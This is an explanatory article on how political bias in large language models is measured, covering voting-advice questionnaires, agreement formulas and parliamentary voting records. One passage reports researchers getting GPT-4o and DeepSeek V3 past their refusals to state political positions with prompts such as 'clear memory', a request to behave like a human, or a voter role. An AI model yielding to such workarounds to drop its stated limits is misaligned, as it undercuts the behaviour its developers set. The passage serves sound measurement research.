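# How political bias in large language models is measured: comparison with party positions and grading by other models

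## What political bias in a language model is and what it is measured against

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on such models. Political bias, in the loosest sense, is a systematic tendency of a model's output to favour one political side. Researchers, journalists and the companies that build the models have tried to measure it since at least 2023. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work and notes that it usually places models somewhere between the centre and the moderate left. How much such a finding means depends on which behaviour the researchers measured and what they counted as neutral.

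The measured bias also depends on how researchers ask the questions. A model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get "yes" on one run and "it depends" on the next. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. Aldahoul and colleagues set it to zero for 43 models and got nearly identical answers on repeated runs, with a median agreement above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Answers still shift with the wording of the prompt and with any role it assigns, such as "you are a member of Congress". Aldahoul and colleagues therefore hold that a model has a different pattern of answers for each way of asking rather than a single ideology.

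Most testers handle the randomness in a chatbot's answers by asking each question several times. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of seven chatbots in which the researchers asked each question three times and kept the most frequent answer. This method can hide how much the answers vary. Arya, the chatbot of the right-wing social network Gab, gave differing answers to 42.5% of the 80 questions.

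The field began with the Political Compass, an online quiz that uses 62 propositions, on subjects from globalisation to abortion, to place the respondent on an economic axis and a social one. In 2023 researchers from three universities plotted 14 language models on a compass of this kind. *AI language models are rife with political biases* (2023), an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 were the most left-wing and libertarian, and Meta's LLaMA the most right-wing and authoritarian. The quiz is still used, although many researchers now doubt that it measures what it seems to.

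### Four things called political bias

In the plainest sense, a model's political bias is the side it picks when it has to choose one. A Danish team tested models with a questionnaire that the news outlet Altinget had given to parliamentary candidates in the 2022 general election. All the models' answers placed them at the centre or to the left of it, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026).

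A model can also slant the text it writes without choosing between options. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, published in the Washington Post, Schaul (2026) had models answer more than two dozen policy questions in at most 30 words each, then checked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90%. The length limit probably affected the results, since presenting both sides takes more words. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more space for context, and OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings.

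Unequal treatment of users or their requests is harder to see, because it shows only when two responses are compared. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and got a long list of harms. The same request about Islam produced a refusal to make a "blanket attack" and a narrower critique of particular doctrines and movements. Neither response includes an explicit political opinion. Phan and colleagues call this kind of unequal treatment covert political bias. They argue that a strong stance is not in itself bias. In their example, a person who hates cats is not biased against them if they dislike every other animal just as much.

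The last form of bias is unequal treatment of named parties. The Danish team built fictitious voters out of real candidates' questionnaire answers and asked chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance far too often, and some models never put the Conservative People's Party or Venstre first. This pattern could not have been predicted from the models' own positions, which were near the Social Democrats, whereas Liberal Alliance is a free-market party of the right. In the United States, Brookings found that most mainstream chatbots gave left-leaning answers to the quiz questions, but when asked to rate Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100, nearly every chatbot gave both parties 50 or did not answer.

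A model can be biased in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether the government should raise the minimum wage, allows only "for" or "against", and gets "for" on every run. The model's position leans left. But when a union organiser asks it for a speech supporting the rise and a restaurant owner asks for one opposing it, both get strong speeches with no caveats, so it treats the two requests evenly. Another model might refuse to choose between "for" and "against", but write the organiser a full speech and the owner three hedged paragraphs with a reminder about low-paid workers. A test of positions alone would detect bias only in the first model, and a comparison of the speeches would detect it only in the second. Neither test would show whether the models mention possible job losses when a student asks for a plain explanation of the issue, or whether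 they describe one party's wage policy more favourably than another's.

### The zero point

Saying that a model leans left assumes a reference point. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) also assumes one when it opens with the aim that ChatGPT should have no political bias "in any direction". In statistics, bias is the distance between an estimate and the true value. Aldahoul and colleagues argue that "political bias" has no proper definition because nobody has properly defined political neutrality, which would have to serve as the true value. They prefer to measure ideology, meaning the pattern of positions a model expresses compared with those of other political actors. Anthropic has conceded much the same, as Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported. Putting a number on bias still requires choosing a reference point, and there are several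 candidates.

The easiest baseline to use is the midpoint of a scale. On the Political Compass, this is the origin of the graph, but its location depends on who wrote the propositions and how they score the answers. Grok moved clearly to the right on the Compass between earlier tests and the Brookings one, while a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center still classed it as an "establishment liberal". Models' descriptions of themselves are no more reliable. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), models rated their own default stance as centrist, but their answers to the individual propositions put them in the libertarian left.

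Using the centre of a country's parliament as the zero point ties the measurement of bias to real politics. Before Sweden's 2026 election, a team led from Chalmers had six models carry out 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues, and compared the resulting texts, about 148,000 in all, with the parties' campaign positions. Five of the models were usually near the middle, while Grok departed from it on migration, crime and gender, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). However, the middle of Swedish politics is not a standard for other countries. Two of the models in Schaul's test argued against the death penalty, which is a left-of-centre position in the United States, where most people support the death penalty, but unremarkable in Sweden, since no European Union country has it.

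A third possible reference point is the median voter, who has half the electorate on either side. Aldahoul and colleagues compared their 43 models with American voters using 46 questions from a large national election survey, and with members of Congress using 1,221 recorded votes. The models looked moderate overall, but the same model could be more liberal than strong Democrats on one topic and more conservative than strong Republicans on another, and these extremes cancelled out in the average. An average score near zero against any reference point, including a parliament, may therefore come from centrist opinions, no opinions, or strong opinions that balance out.

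Under an equal-treatment standard, a model is unbiased if it gives equally good help with matched requests from opposing political sides. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* describes a standard of this kind for Claude, based on equal depth, engagement and rigour. This approach avoids having to decide where the political centre lies on wages or guns, but someone still has to decide which requests match. Phan and colleagues pair socialism with capitalism and Obama with Reagan, which seems fair, but a reader could reasonably doubt that Islam and Christianity, another of their pairs, are opposing counterparts in American politics.

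Under the last candidate standard, a text is neutral if readers on both sides see no slant in it. Harrison (2025), writing for the Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. The study surveyed 10,000 Americans, and Schaul reports that they preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party. Agreement across party lines is good evidence of how readers perceive a text but weaker evidence of whether the text is fair, since an accurate statement can strike many readers as partisan.

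Even when the zero point is fixed, "neutral" covers more than one behaviour. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) gives the middle score on its five-point scale to responses that present both sides evenly, decline to commit, or are truly ambivalent. Giving two sides equal weight is also a choice with consequences. When Schaul asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, Gemini offered arguments for and against, and was the only model to make a case for conquest. It may be wiser to claim less than full neutrality. *NewsBench* (2026), which tests AI answers about the news, uses "approximate neutrality" as its best verdict.

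### Two ways of measuring

One family of methods, called party-alignment metrics, compares a model's answers with the recorded positions or votes of real parties. Much of the data comes from voting advice applications, which are election tools such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and Switzerland's Smartvote. Before an election, parties or candidates state whether they agree with each item on a list of policy statements. Voters then respond to the same list, and the tool ranks the parties or candidates by how well they match. Researchers put the tested model in the voter's place, generally with a forced choice between fixed answers such as "for" and "against". The simplest agreement score is the percentage of statements on which the model and a party give the same answer, so a model that sides with a party on 30 of 40 statements scores 75%.

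Researchers can also place the model on the axes that political scientists use for parties. The left-right axis here covers only economic issues, such as taxes, public spending and regulation. The GAL-TAN axis covers socio-cultural issues, such as immigration and gender, and runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. Experts place each party on both axes. A single axis would make a party such as Denmark's Social Democrats look moderate, because they combine a generous welfare state with strict immigration rules.

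In the other family of methods, the tested model writes freely and a second language model, the evaluator, scores the response according to a rubric, the written criteria in its instructions. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compares two online encyclopedias, the rubric sets eight requirements for a neutral article, including presenting all significant viewpoints in proportion, separating facts from opinions and avoiding judgemental language. Other rubrics measure even-handedness, which means helping equally willingly and equally well with matched requests from opposing political sides. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), which uses a rubric of this kind, the evaluator sees a request for each side of a topic together with the model's two responses, and chooses one of three verdicts. It then rates each response separately for how far it complies with the request and how heavily it hedges.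 The difference between the two sides' ratings shows which side received more refusals or more caveats.

Researchers use language models as evaluators mostly because few teams could read 148,000 texts. Schaul, a reporter, sorted one set of answers by hand and used a small OpenAI model to sort the repeated runs. The model agreed with Schaul's own sorting in 98% of cases. But an evaluator may have a political leaning of its own.

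### Why the result matters now

Nearly half of Americans use AI for news at least occasionally, according to a March 2026 survey that Schaul cites. It is less clear whether a model's ordinary political lean changes anyone's mind. In an experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards its position, but the researchers detected persuasion only in conversations where they had told the model to argue one side.

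Governments have begun to require neutrality in their contracts for language models. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, tells US agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them. The order defines "large language model" but does not define "neutral".

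The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) followed in December with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo requires such terms in new contracts and lapses after two years unless OMB extends it. Agencies that want more assurance may ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticised the reliance on vendors to evaluate themselves.

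The order remained in force in autumn 2026, though agencies were applying it differently. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, dropped most of the "unbiased AI principles" wording from a contract clause that took effect on October 19. The clause now requires "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), but the government keeps the right to run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". A Pentagon memo dated October 20 calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplies model contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Neither the executive order nor the budget office's memo sets a zero point or a passing score, so a vendor can report the measure on which its model does best.

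## Comparing a model's answers with parties' questionnaire answers

In early 2023 Merel van den Broek, a master's student in linguistics, had ChatGPT fill in Stemwijzer, a Dutch voting advice application. The answers showed a clear left-liberal bias, according to Universiteit Leiden's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias in Stemwijzer voting advice application* (2023). Researchers in Germany and Denmark have since run similar tests on more models.

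### The statements and the parties' answers

Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) publishes the Wahl-O-Mat. Before each election, a team that includes political scientists, statisticians and young voters drafts statements that cover the main issues and set the parties apart. The 38 statements for the federal election of February 2025 included proposals for a general speed limit on motorways, a return to nuclear power and a minimum wage of 15 euros. The parties receive the statements in advance and mark each one "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025, *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*). They can add a short justification.

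The parties' own answers determine which side each reply favours, whereas the creators of a quiz such as the Political Compass decide this themselves. For example, one of the 2025 statements was that voluntary work should count towards a person's pension. This is not obviously a left-wing or a right-wing demand, but researchers do not have to classify it, because agreeing with it brings the model closer to the parties that also agreed.

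A German reader can also interpret "agrees with the Greens on 80% of the statements" more easily than a pair of coordinates, and a researcher can compare that figure with how often the Greens agree with the Social Democrats. The parties answer a new list of statements at every election, which keeps the comparison current. Their answers record the positions they declare during a campaign, not how their members vote in parliament.

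### Asking the questions and coding the replies

Researchers next need a prompt that gets a usable answer from the model. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) told each model that it was an honest bot that evaluates political statements based on its opinion. They then gave it one statement, asked "Do you agree?" and allowed "Yes", "Neutral" or "No". The model had to wrap its choice in tags so that software could find it in a longer reply. The researchers coded yes as 0, neutral as 1 and no as 2. When a reply did not fit the format, they read it and assigned the option that matched its content.

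Some models refuse to take a position on the statements. Dormuth and colleagues asked three models for a "neutral, favorable or unfavorable view" of each statement and a clear answer, and needed workarounds for two of them. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered after the instruction "clear memory" or, where that failed, after a request to behave like a human. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3 replied that it was neutral because an AI cannot give personal opinions, and took positions only when told to assume the role of a voter.

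DeepSeek's first reply is a refusal, although it contains the word "neutral". A researcher can code the reply as a neutral position, leave the statement out of the comparison, or press the model until it picks a side, and each choice leads to a different score.

### Two agreement formulas

In the Wahl-O-Mat itself, a party gets 2 points for a statement if its answer is the same as the user's, 1 point if exactly one of the two is neutral, and 0 if they are opposed (bpb, *Rechenmodell*, 2022). Users can mark a statement as important, which doubles its points. Skipped statements count toward neither the party's total nor the maximum. In bpb's example, a user skips two of 38 statements and doubles seven, so the maximum is 29 × 2 + 7 × 4 = 86 points. The closest party has 54 points, or 62.8% of the maximum.

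Without the double weighting, this is a simple match percentage with half credit for neutral answers. With N statements and answers coded 0, 1 and 2, as in the study by Exler and colleagues, it is:

agreement = 100 × (1/N) × Σ (1 − |a_model − a_party| / 2)

Other tools offer a finer scale of answers. Switzerland's Smartvote codes "no" as 0, "rather no" as 25, "rather yes" as 75 and "yes" as 100. Smartvote's *Methodenbeschreibung* (2026) compares a voter who answers "yes" to four questions with a candidate who answers "no", "rather no", "rather yes" and "yes". The differences are 100, 75, 25 and 0, which add up to 200 out of a possible 400, so their agreement is 50%.

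A second formula for the same 0-to-100 scale squares each difference before averaging:

score = 100 × (1 − mean((a_model − a_party)²) / 100²)

Squaring makes small differences count for less. A gap of 25 points lowers agreement by a quarter of a statement under Smartvote's formula but only a sixteenth under the squared one, while a full contradiction lowers it by a whole statement under both. Smartvote's example pair would score 59.4% instead of 50%. Squaring also raises the agreement scores of neutral answers, which sit at 50 on this scale. A model that answers "neutral" to everything scores 50% agreement with a party that always takes a side under Smartvote's formula, and 75% under the squared one.

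An invented example shows what a single refusal can do. A model answers four statements and refuses the fifth:

| Statement | Model | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | agree | agree | agree | disagree |
| Introduce a motorway speed limit | agree | agree | neutral | disagree |
| Return to nuclear power | disagree | disagree | disagree | neutral |
| Allow national referendums | agree | disagree | neutral | agree |
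| Make a year of social service compulsory | refuses | agree | neutral | disagree |

On the first four statements, Party A collects 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 6 points, Party B 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6 and Party C 0 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, out of a maximum of 8. The ranking then depends on the fifth:

| What the researcher does with the refusal | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the statement out | 75% | 75% | 37.5% |
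| Codes it as neutral | 70% | 80% | 40% |
| Presses the model, which then says "agree" | 80% | 70% | 30% |

If the researcher leaves the statement out, A and B tie. If the researcher codes the refusal as neutral, B comes first, because B was also neutral and gets full credit, while A gets half. If the model agrees when pressed to answer, A comes first. The squared formula ranks B first in all three cases (with 90% against A's 75% when the refusal counts as neutral), because B loses little for its two neutral answers. One refusal matters less among 38 statements, but a model that refuses one statement often refuses many.

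Even when a model answers every question, its party match can depend on the numbers that the test's designers assign to the answer options. Smartvote, for example, puts "rather yes" twice as far from "rather no" as from "yes". *Hidden Distances* (2026) varied the spacing between answers for a Danish candidate test and found that it changed which parties users were likely to match with. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, obtained the algorithm of another Danish test through a freedom of information request. When the group altered the weights slightly and dropped some of the 20 questions, different candidates from different parties could rank first. Both studies are about human users, but the same arithmetic applies when a language model answers the questions. A careful study would therefore report a model's party ranking under more than one scoring rule.

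### Results from the 2025 German election

Exler and colleagues tested seven models with downloadable weights: a small and a large version of both Llama 2 and Llama 3 from Meta, the small Mistral 7B, and two mid-sized models, DeepSeek R1 and s1. They used the original German statements and an English translation, and compared the answers with those of 12 parties. Dormuth and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1. They asked every question five times and scored the answers with the official formula, including the double weighting. They finished nine days before the vote. The table shows the agreement scores in percent. The last two columns are averages over Exler and colleagues' seven models.

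| Party | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 | R1 (Llama version) | Seven models, German | Seven models, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party (left) | 81 | 78 | 70 | 68 | 67 |
| Greens (centre-left) | 80 | 85 | 74 | 67 | 66 |
| SPD (centre-left) | 75 | 86 | 68 | 67 | 65 |
| BSW (left, newly formed) | 65 | 67 | 57 | – | – |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 48 | 45 | 49 | 47 | 43 |
| FDP (centre-right, liberal) | 41 | 44 | 52 | 48 | 47 |
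| AfD (far right) | 27 | 25 | 32 | 39 | 36 |

In every column, the Left Party, the Greens and the SPD are at the top and the AfD is at the bottom. The order among the top three means little. One statement out of 38 is worth 2.6 points, and GPT-4o's agreement with the Left Party had a standard deviation of 11.8 points over the five runs, so the party's one-point lead over the Greens could easily be chance. The gap of more than 50 points between the Left Party and the AfD is too large to be chance. A third study of the same 38 statements, by Kurtulus and Kruspe, compared ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek. According to a summary by Fratzscher (2026) in *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen*, how closely the answers matched particular parties differed between models and could depend on the wording of the prompt.

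The high scores in the first three columns depend on how the researchers handled refusals. DeepSeek V3 scored 86% agreement with the SPD while playing a voter. If the researchers had instead coded its refusals as neutral, its scores would have moved towards 50% for every party. Neutral answers had this effect on Mistral 7B's scores. It answered "neutral" to all but three of the English statements, and its agreement with the 12 parties ranged only from 51% to 59%.

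#### Model size

To compare models by a single number, Exler and colleagues converted the agreement scores into an imaginary parliament. Each of the five parties in the Bundestag gets seats in proportion to its agreement with the model. The parties' positions follow their seating order, with −1 for the Left Party, −0.5 for the SPD, 0 for the Greens, 0.5 for the CDU/CSU and 1 for the AfD. The model's score is the average position of all the seats. Llama 3 70B in English agreed 79% with the Left Party, 70% each with the SPD and the Greens, 38% with the CDU/CSU and 25% with the AfD, which gives a score of about −0.25, or 25% to the left of the centre.

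On this scale, the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) averaged 9% to the left, those with 32 billion 14%, and those with 70 billion 22%. The difference between the first two groups is less certain, because Mistral's neutral answers lower the small models' average, and the other two small models average about 12%. The increase at 70 billion is better supported, because it also appears within each generation of Llama. The published agreement scores imply a rise from about 11% to 19% between the small and large Llama 2, and from about 13% to 24% for Llama 3. It is unclear whether the increase holds outside the Llama family, since both of the largest models belong to it.

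The seating order makes the Greens the zero point of the percentage scale, so a model that agreed only with the Greens would count as perfectly centrist. The scale is useful for ranking models against each other but gives little information about how far left any of them is.

#### The language of the prompt

Models scored an average of 15.0% to the left when prompted in English and 13.5% when prompted in German. Individual models shifted more, by 3.5 points on average, but not all in the same direction. Llama 2 7B scored 6.8 points further left in English, while DeepSeek R1 and Mistral scored further left in German.

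How often the models took a side also differed between languages. Both Llama 3 models gave more than 20 neutral answers in German and none in English, and s1 went from 21 to none. On average, the models also rejected seven more proposals in English, which can shift agreement scores if a model tends to say no whatever the proposal. However, the prompts differed in more than language, because the English one included an instruction never to explain answers that is missing from the German one printed in the paper.

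*Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier study by three of the same researchers, found the reverse. It used the Wahl-O-Mat for that year's European election, and most models took clearer positions in German and tended towards neutral answers in English. The two results suggest that the prompt language can change a model's score in a direction that nobody can yet predict.

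### The Danish study of 2026

Danish voting tools collect answers from individual candidates instead of party headquarters. The University of Copenhagen study used candidate tests from the 2022 and 2026 general elections. In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and two colleagues asked models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families to take positions on the tests' statements, without giving them any background information.

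The team mapped the statements onto two dimensions, economic left-right and libertarian-authoritarian, instead of calculating one percentage per party. On this map, the models were at the centre or to the left of it. Such a map can distinguish two models that agree with a party equally often but on different issues, one on taxes and the other on immigration. But someone has to decide which dimension each statement belongs to, which requires some of the judgement that direct matching avoids.

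The finding is in the same direction as the German ones, and the studies tested some of the same model families (ChatGPT, Llama and Mistral). But they used different statements, parties and scales, so their results cannot show whether the models lean further left in one country than in the other.

### Agreeing with a party, knowing its position and recommending it

Researchers need separate tests to measure how closely a model's answers match a party's and how accurately the model describes that party's positions. A model might answer "yes" to a 35-hour week but name the wrong parties as supporters. Another might report every party's position correctly but decline to give one of its own.

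Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested only models' knowledge of party positions in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector. They also used the Wahl-O-Mat, but asked each model how a given party would respond to a statement rather than what the model itself thought, to avoid introducing a bias by making it play a voter. The test covers 4,788 positions from 64 parties in the federal elections of 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o Mini tied for the best result of the 39 models, with 67.1% right. Larger models generally did better. The median for small European models was 31.2%, slightly below the score expected from random guessing among three options.

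Chatbots can misstate parties' positions even when they have access to the manifestos. Dormuth and colleagues also examined two German chatbots that look up passages in the manifestos before they answer. They asked both tools where five parties stood on the 38 statements and compared the replies with the parties' own Wahl-O-Mat answers. Wahl.Chat's replies differed from the parties' answers in 25% of cases, and in 5.5% it reported the opposite position. The FDP, for example, had agreed that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels, but Wahl.Chat inferred from the party's enthusiasm for climate-friendly technology that it opposed such systems.

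The other tool, WAHLWEISE, differed from the parties' own answers in 54% of cases, partly because the researchers counted refusals and missing information as neutral. But it also answered that the SPD, then the chancellor's party, did not support further military aid for Ukraine, which the party's manifesto explicitly promised. The question format affected this tool's answers too. It often answered "neutral" when the question offered that option. When the researchers asked only whether the party agreed or not, 84 of those neutral answers changed to disagreement, as did 15 that had been agreement.

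To recommend a party to a voter, a model has to combine information about the parties with the voter's preferences. Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 German survey respondents and asked which party each should vote for. Following the advice would have led most respondents to a party closer to their views, especially those with little formal education or interest in politics.

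However, the errors did not follow the pattern of the agreement scores. Gemini recommended the AfD about 1.5 times as often as did a standard formula that matches voters to the nearest party and gives more weight to the issues each voter cares about. Gemini hardly ever recommended the Left Party, which had the highest agreement score with GPT-4o.

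## Comparing a model's votes with parliamentary voting records

Parliamentary voting records contain far more material than election questionnaires. Members of parliament vote on thousands of proposals that nobody chose for a test, and the results are public. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had language models vote on motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments and compared the models' votes with the parties' votes.

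The models were already old when the paper appeared in January 2026, so the results illustrate the method but are not evidence about today's models. Two came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini). Six were small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Falcon3-7B, Gemma2-9B, DeepSeek-7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers added NorskGPT for the Norwegian motions and Águila-7B for the Spanish ones.

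### The motions and the votes

A motion is a formal proposal by a member of parliament that asks the government to do something or expresses a view. The three datasets, together called PoliBias, contain these numbers of motions and parties:

| Dataset | Parliament | Years | Motions | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoliBiasNL | Dutch Second Chamber | 2022–2024 | 2,701 | 15 |
| PoliBiasNO | Norwegian Storting | 2018–2024 | 10,584 | 9 |
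| PoliBiasES | Spanish Congress of Deputies | 2016–2025 | 2,480 | 10 |

Chen and colleagues aimed to include every motion from the chosen period, so that no expert's choice of questions could bias the test. The mix of subjects still depends on which motions politicians file, so a party that files one on animal welfare every week gives that subject more weight in the score.

The researchers gave the models only the operative clauses, the part of each motion that proposes action. These typically come after a title, an introduction and several recitals, which give the reasons for the motion and are often written to persuade. For example, a motion might describe in alarmed language how young families wait years for a home, then propose that the government release public land for building. A model that read the whole motion might vote "for" because of the alarmed language rather than the proposal.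 Some operative clauses are hard to judge alone, though, because they refer to things that members of parliament know about but a model does not, such as "the committee's second recommendation".

The researchers coded a party's vote as 1 if it was in favour and −1 if it was against. The Spanish source lists more than 270,000 votes by individual deputies, so they used the majority position within each party. They coded Spanish abstentions as 0. The Dutch parties GroenLinks and the Labour Party (PvdA) merged during the period, and where their earlier votes differed, the researchers gave the merged party a 0. Another Dutch party, NSC, did not exist at the start of the period, so they gave it the earlier votes of its leader, Pieter Omtzigt.

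Each model received the instruction "Vote for or against the following motion" and had to reply with only "for" or "against". For the Spanish motions, it could also abstain. The temperature was zero, so each model always gave its most probable answer. Nearly all the replies were usable, but Mistral-7B failed to give a valid vote on 14.9% of the Dutch motions (about 400).

Chen and colleagues also tried five variations of the prompt on the Dutch and Norwegian motions, such as using "support" and "oppose" as the options or reversing the order of the options. The small models changed some of their votes, and the two OpenAI models changed very few. The overall pattern of agreement with the parties hardly changed.

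### Which parties the models voted with

In the Netherlands, the models' simple percentage of matching votes was highest with the Socialist Party (SP), the Party for the Animals (PvdD), the merged GroenLinks-PvdA and DENK, a party with roots in the country's migrant communities. It was lowest with two far-right parties, the PVV and Forum for Democracy. In Norway, the Red Party, the Socialist Left and the Greens ranked first, with Labour in the middle and the Conservatives and the Progress Party last. The Spanish ranking also ran from left to right, with the conservative PP and the far-right Vox at the bottom. NorskGPT and Águila-7B had the same ranking order as the general models.

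This matches the direction of the German questionnaire results, on a much larger set of issues. But if a large set includes many uncontroversial votes, it is harder to tell which party a model is closer to, because a model that supports those measures agrees with every party. Aldahoul and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked models to decide 1,749 US Supreme Court cases. Most models agreed about equally often with justices appointed by Democrats and by Republicans, largely because many of the court's decisions are unanimous or nearly so.

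### From votes to a position on the map

Chen and colleagues also wanted to place the models on the left-right and GAL-TAN axes, which required knowing where the parties stand.

They took the parties' positions from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate the parties of the country they specialise in. The latest round covers 279 parties in 31 countries and draws on 609 experts (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025, *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe*). Both axes run from 0 to 10, with 5 as the centre, and a party's score is the average of the experts' ratings. In the codebook for the previous round (Bakker, Hooghe and colleagues, 2020, *2019 Chapel Hill Expert Survey*), the GAL-TAN question contrasts personal freedoms, such as abortion rights and same-sex marriage, with order and tradition. Immigration has a separate scale.

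To learn how votes relate to these ratings, the researchers made a table with one row per party and one column per motion, and set each party's two expert ratings beside its row. Ordinary regression would give each motion a weight so that each party's weighted votes add up to its ratings. With thousands of motions and at most 15 parties, countless sets of weights would fit perfectly, and most of them would be useless for predicting a new voter's ratings.

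Partial least squares regression avoids this by first condensing the votes into a few summary scores. In its simplest form, with one axis and one summary score, it works like this:

1. Give each motion a weight according to how closely the parties' votes on it follow their expert ratings. If the parties on the traditional side voted for a motion and the others against, it gets a large positive weight. If all the parties voted the same way, it gets none.
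2. Add up each party's weighted votes to get its summary score.
3. Fit a straight line that converts summary scores into expert ratings.

The full method can repeat these steps to capture what the first score missed. A more common technique, principal component analysis, uses only the votes and finds the direction in which they differ most. In a parliament, that direction may separate government from opposition rather than left from right, which is a good reason to use the experts' ratings as well.

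Chen and colleagues checked the method with leave-one-out validation. They removed one party, fitted the regression on the others, predicted the missing party's position from its votes, and repeated this for each party. The predictions explained between 81% and 97% of the variance in the expert ratings, where 100% would mean a perfect match. A different regression method gave very similar positions for the models.

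The researchers then applied the fitted formulas to the models' votes, treating each model as a new party. The models' votes weren't used in the fitting, so they could not distort the axes. But the formulas were validated only on parties, whose votes tend to follow a consistent line. The validation doesn't show that they work for a voter that decides at random or approves nearly everything.

### What happens to a voter without politics

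A small invented parliament shows where such voters would land. It has three parties, which experts place at 2 (Left), 5 (Centre) and 8 (Right) on the GAL-TAN axis. They have voted on 12 motions:

| Number of motions | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | for | for | against |
| 3 | for | against | against |
| 2 | against | for | for |
| 2 | against | against | for |
| 2 | for | for | for |

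The regression gives equal weight to the ten motions that divide Left from Right, and no weight to the two that all three parties support. The resulting formula is:

position = 5 + 0.3 × (votes in common with Right − votes in common with Left)

The Left party shares 12 votes with itself and 2 with Right, so the formula places it at 5 + 0.3 × (2 − 12) = 2, which is its expert rating. The formula also reproduces the ratings of Centre and Right. The table below shows the agreement scores and positions of three artificial voters, averaged over many attempts for the two that toss coins.

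| Voter | Left | Centre | Right | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin on every motion | 50% | 50% | 50% | 5.0 |
| Always votes "for" | 67% | 58% | 50% | 4.4 |
| Copies Left half the time, otherwise tosses a coin | 75% | 54% | 33% | 3.5 |

The coin-tosser's position is 5, which makes it look like a perfect moderate. The constant "for" voter agrees most with Left, but only because Left supported more motions than the other parties did, and it lands close to the centre. The last voter takes all its politics from Left, but its random votes move it halfway towards Centre. Adding more motions would not help, because the coin-tosser's position would become more precise but stay at 5.

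Some models vote for almost every proposal, so their agreement with a party is weak evidence of a political leaning. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament with Large Language Models* (2025) put 47 proposals to several models without assigning them a role. Llama 3 70B and Qwen 72B each voted for all but four, and Llama 3 8B voted for all but one. Their votes best matched those of the Socialists and Democrats and the liberal Renew group, which the paper treats as consistent with earlier findings of a left-of-centre bias. However, a model that votes for everything will always best match the groups that approve the most proposals.

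### The Dutch discrepancy

The models' positions on the Dutch map seem inconsistent with their votes. GroenLinks-PvdA and the Party for the Animals are among the four parties the models agreed with most, and experts put both at about 1 to 2 on the GAL-TAN axis. But the models are at about 5 to 6 on that axis, near DENK and two Christian parties, the ChristenUnie and the CDA. On the economic axis the models are at about 4 to 6, which Chen and colleagues call centre-left, although the midpoint of the scale is 5.

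The two results are compatible. Agreement scores show which party the model agrees with most, while its position on the map also depends on how far that party is ahead of the others. A model that votes with GroenLinks-PvdA somewhat more often than with the PVV can agree most with a progressive party and still be placed in the middle of the map.

It is less clear why the models end up there. They may vote partly at random, as the last voter in the example does, or lean towards one answer whatever the motion. Their votes may also reflect a real mixture of positions, such as progressive on climate and traditional on crime. When the prompt was varied, the small models changed enough votes to make randomness plausible for them, but the two OpenAI models were very stable. Some models also strongly favoured one of the two answers. Stability does not rule out that explanation, because a model that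 always votes "for" would give the same votes however the prompt was reworded.

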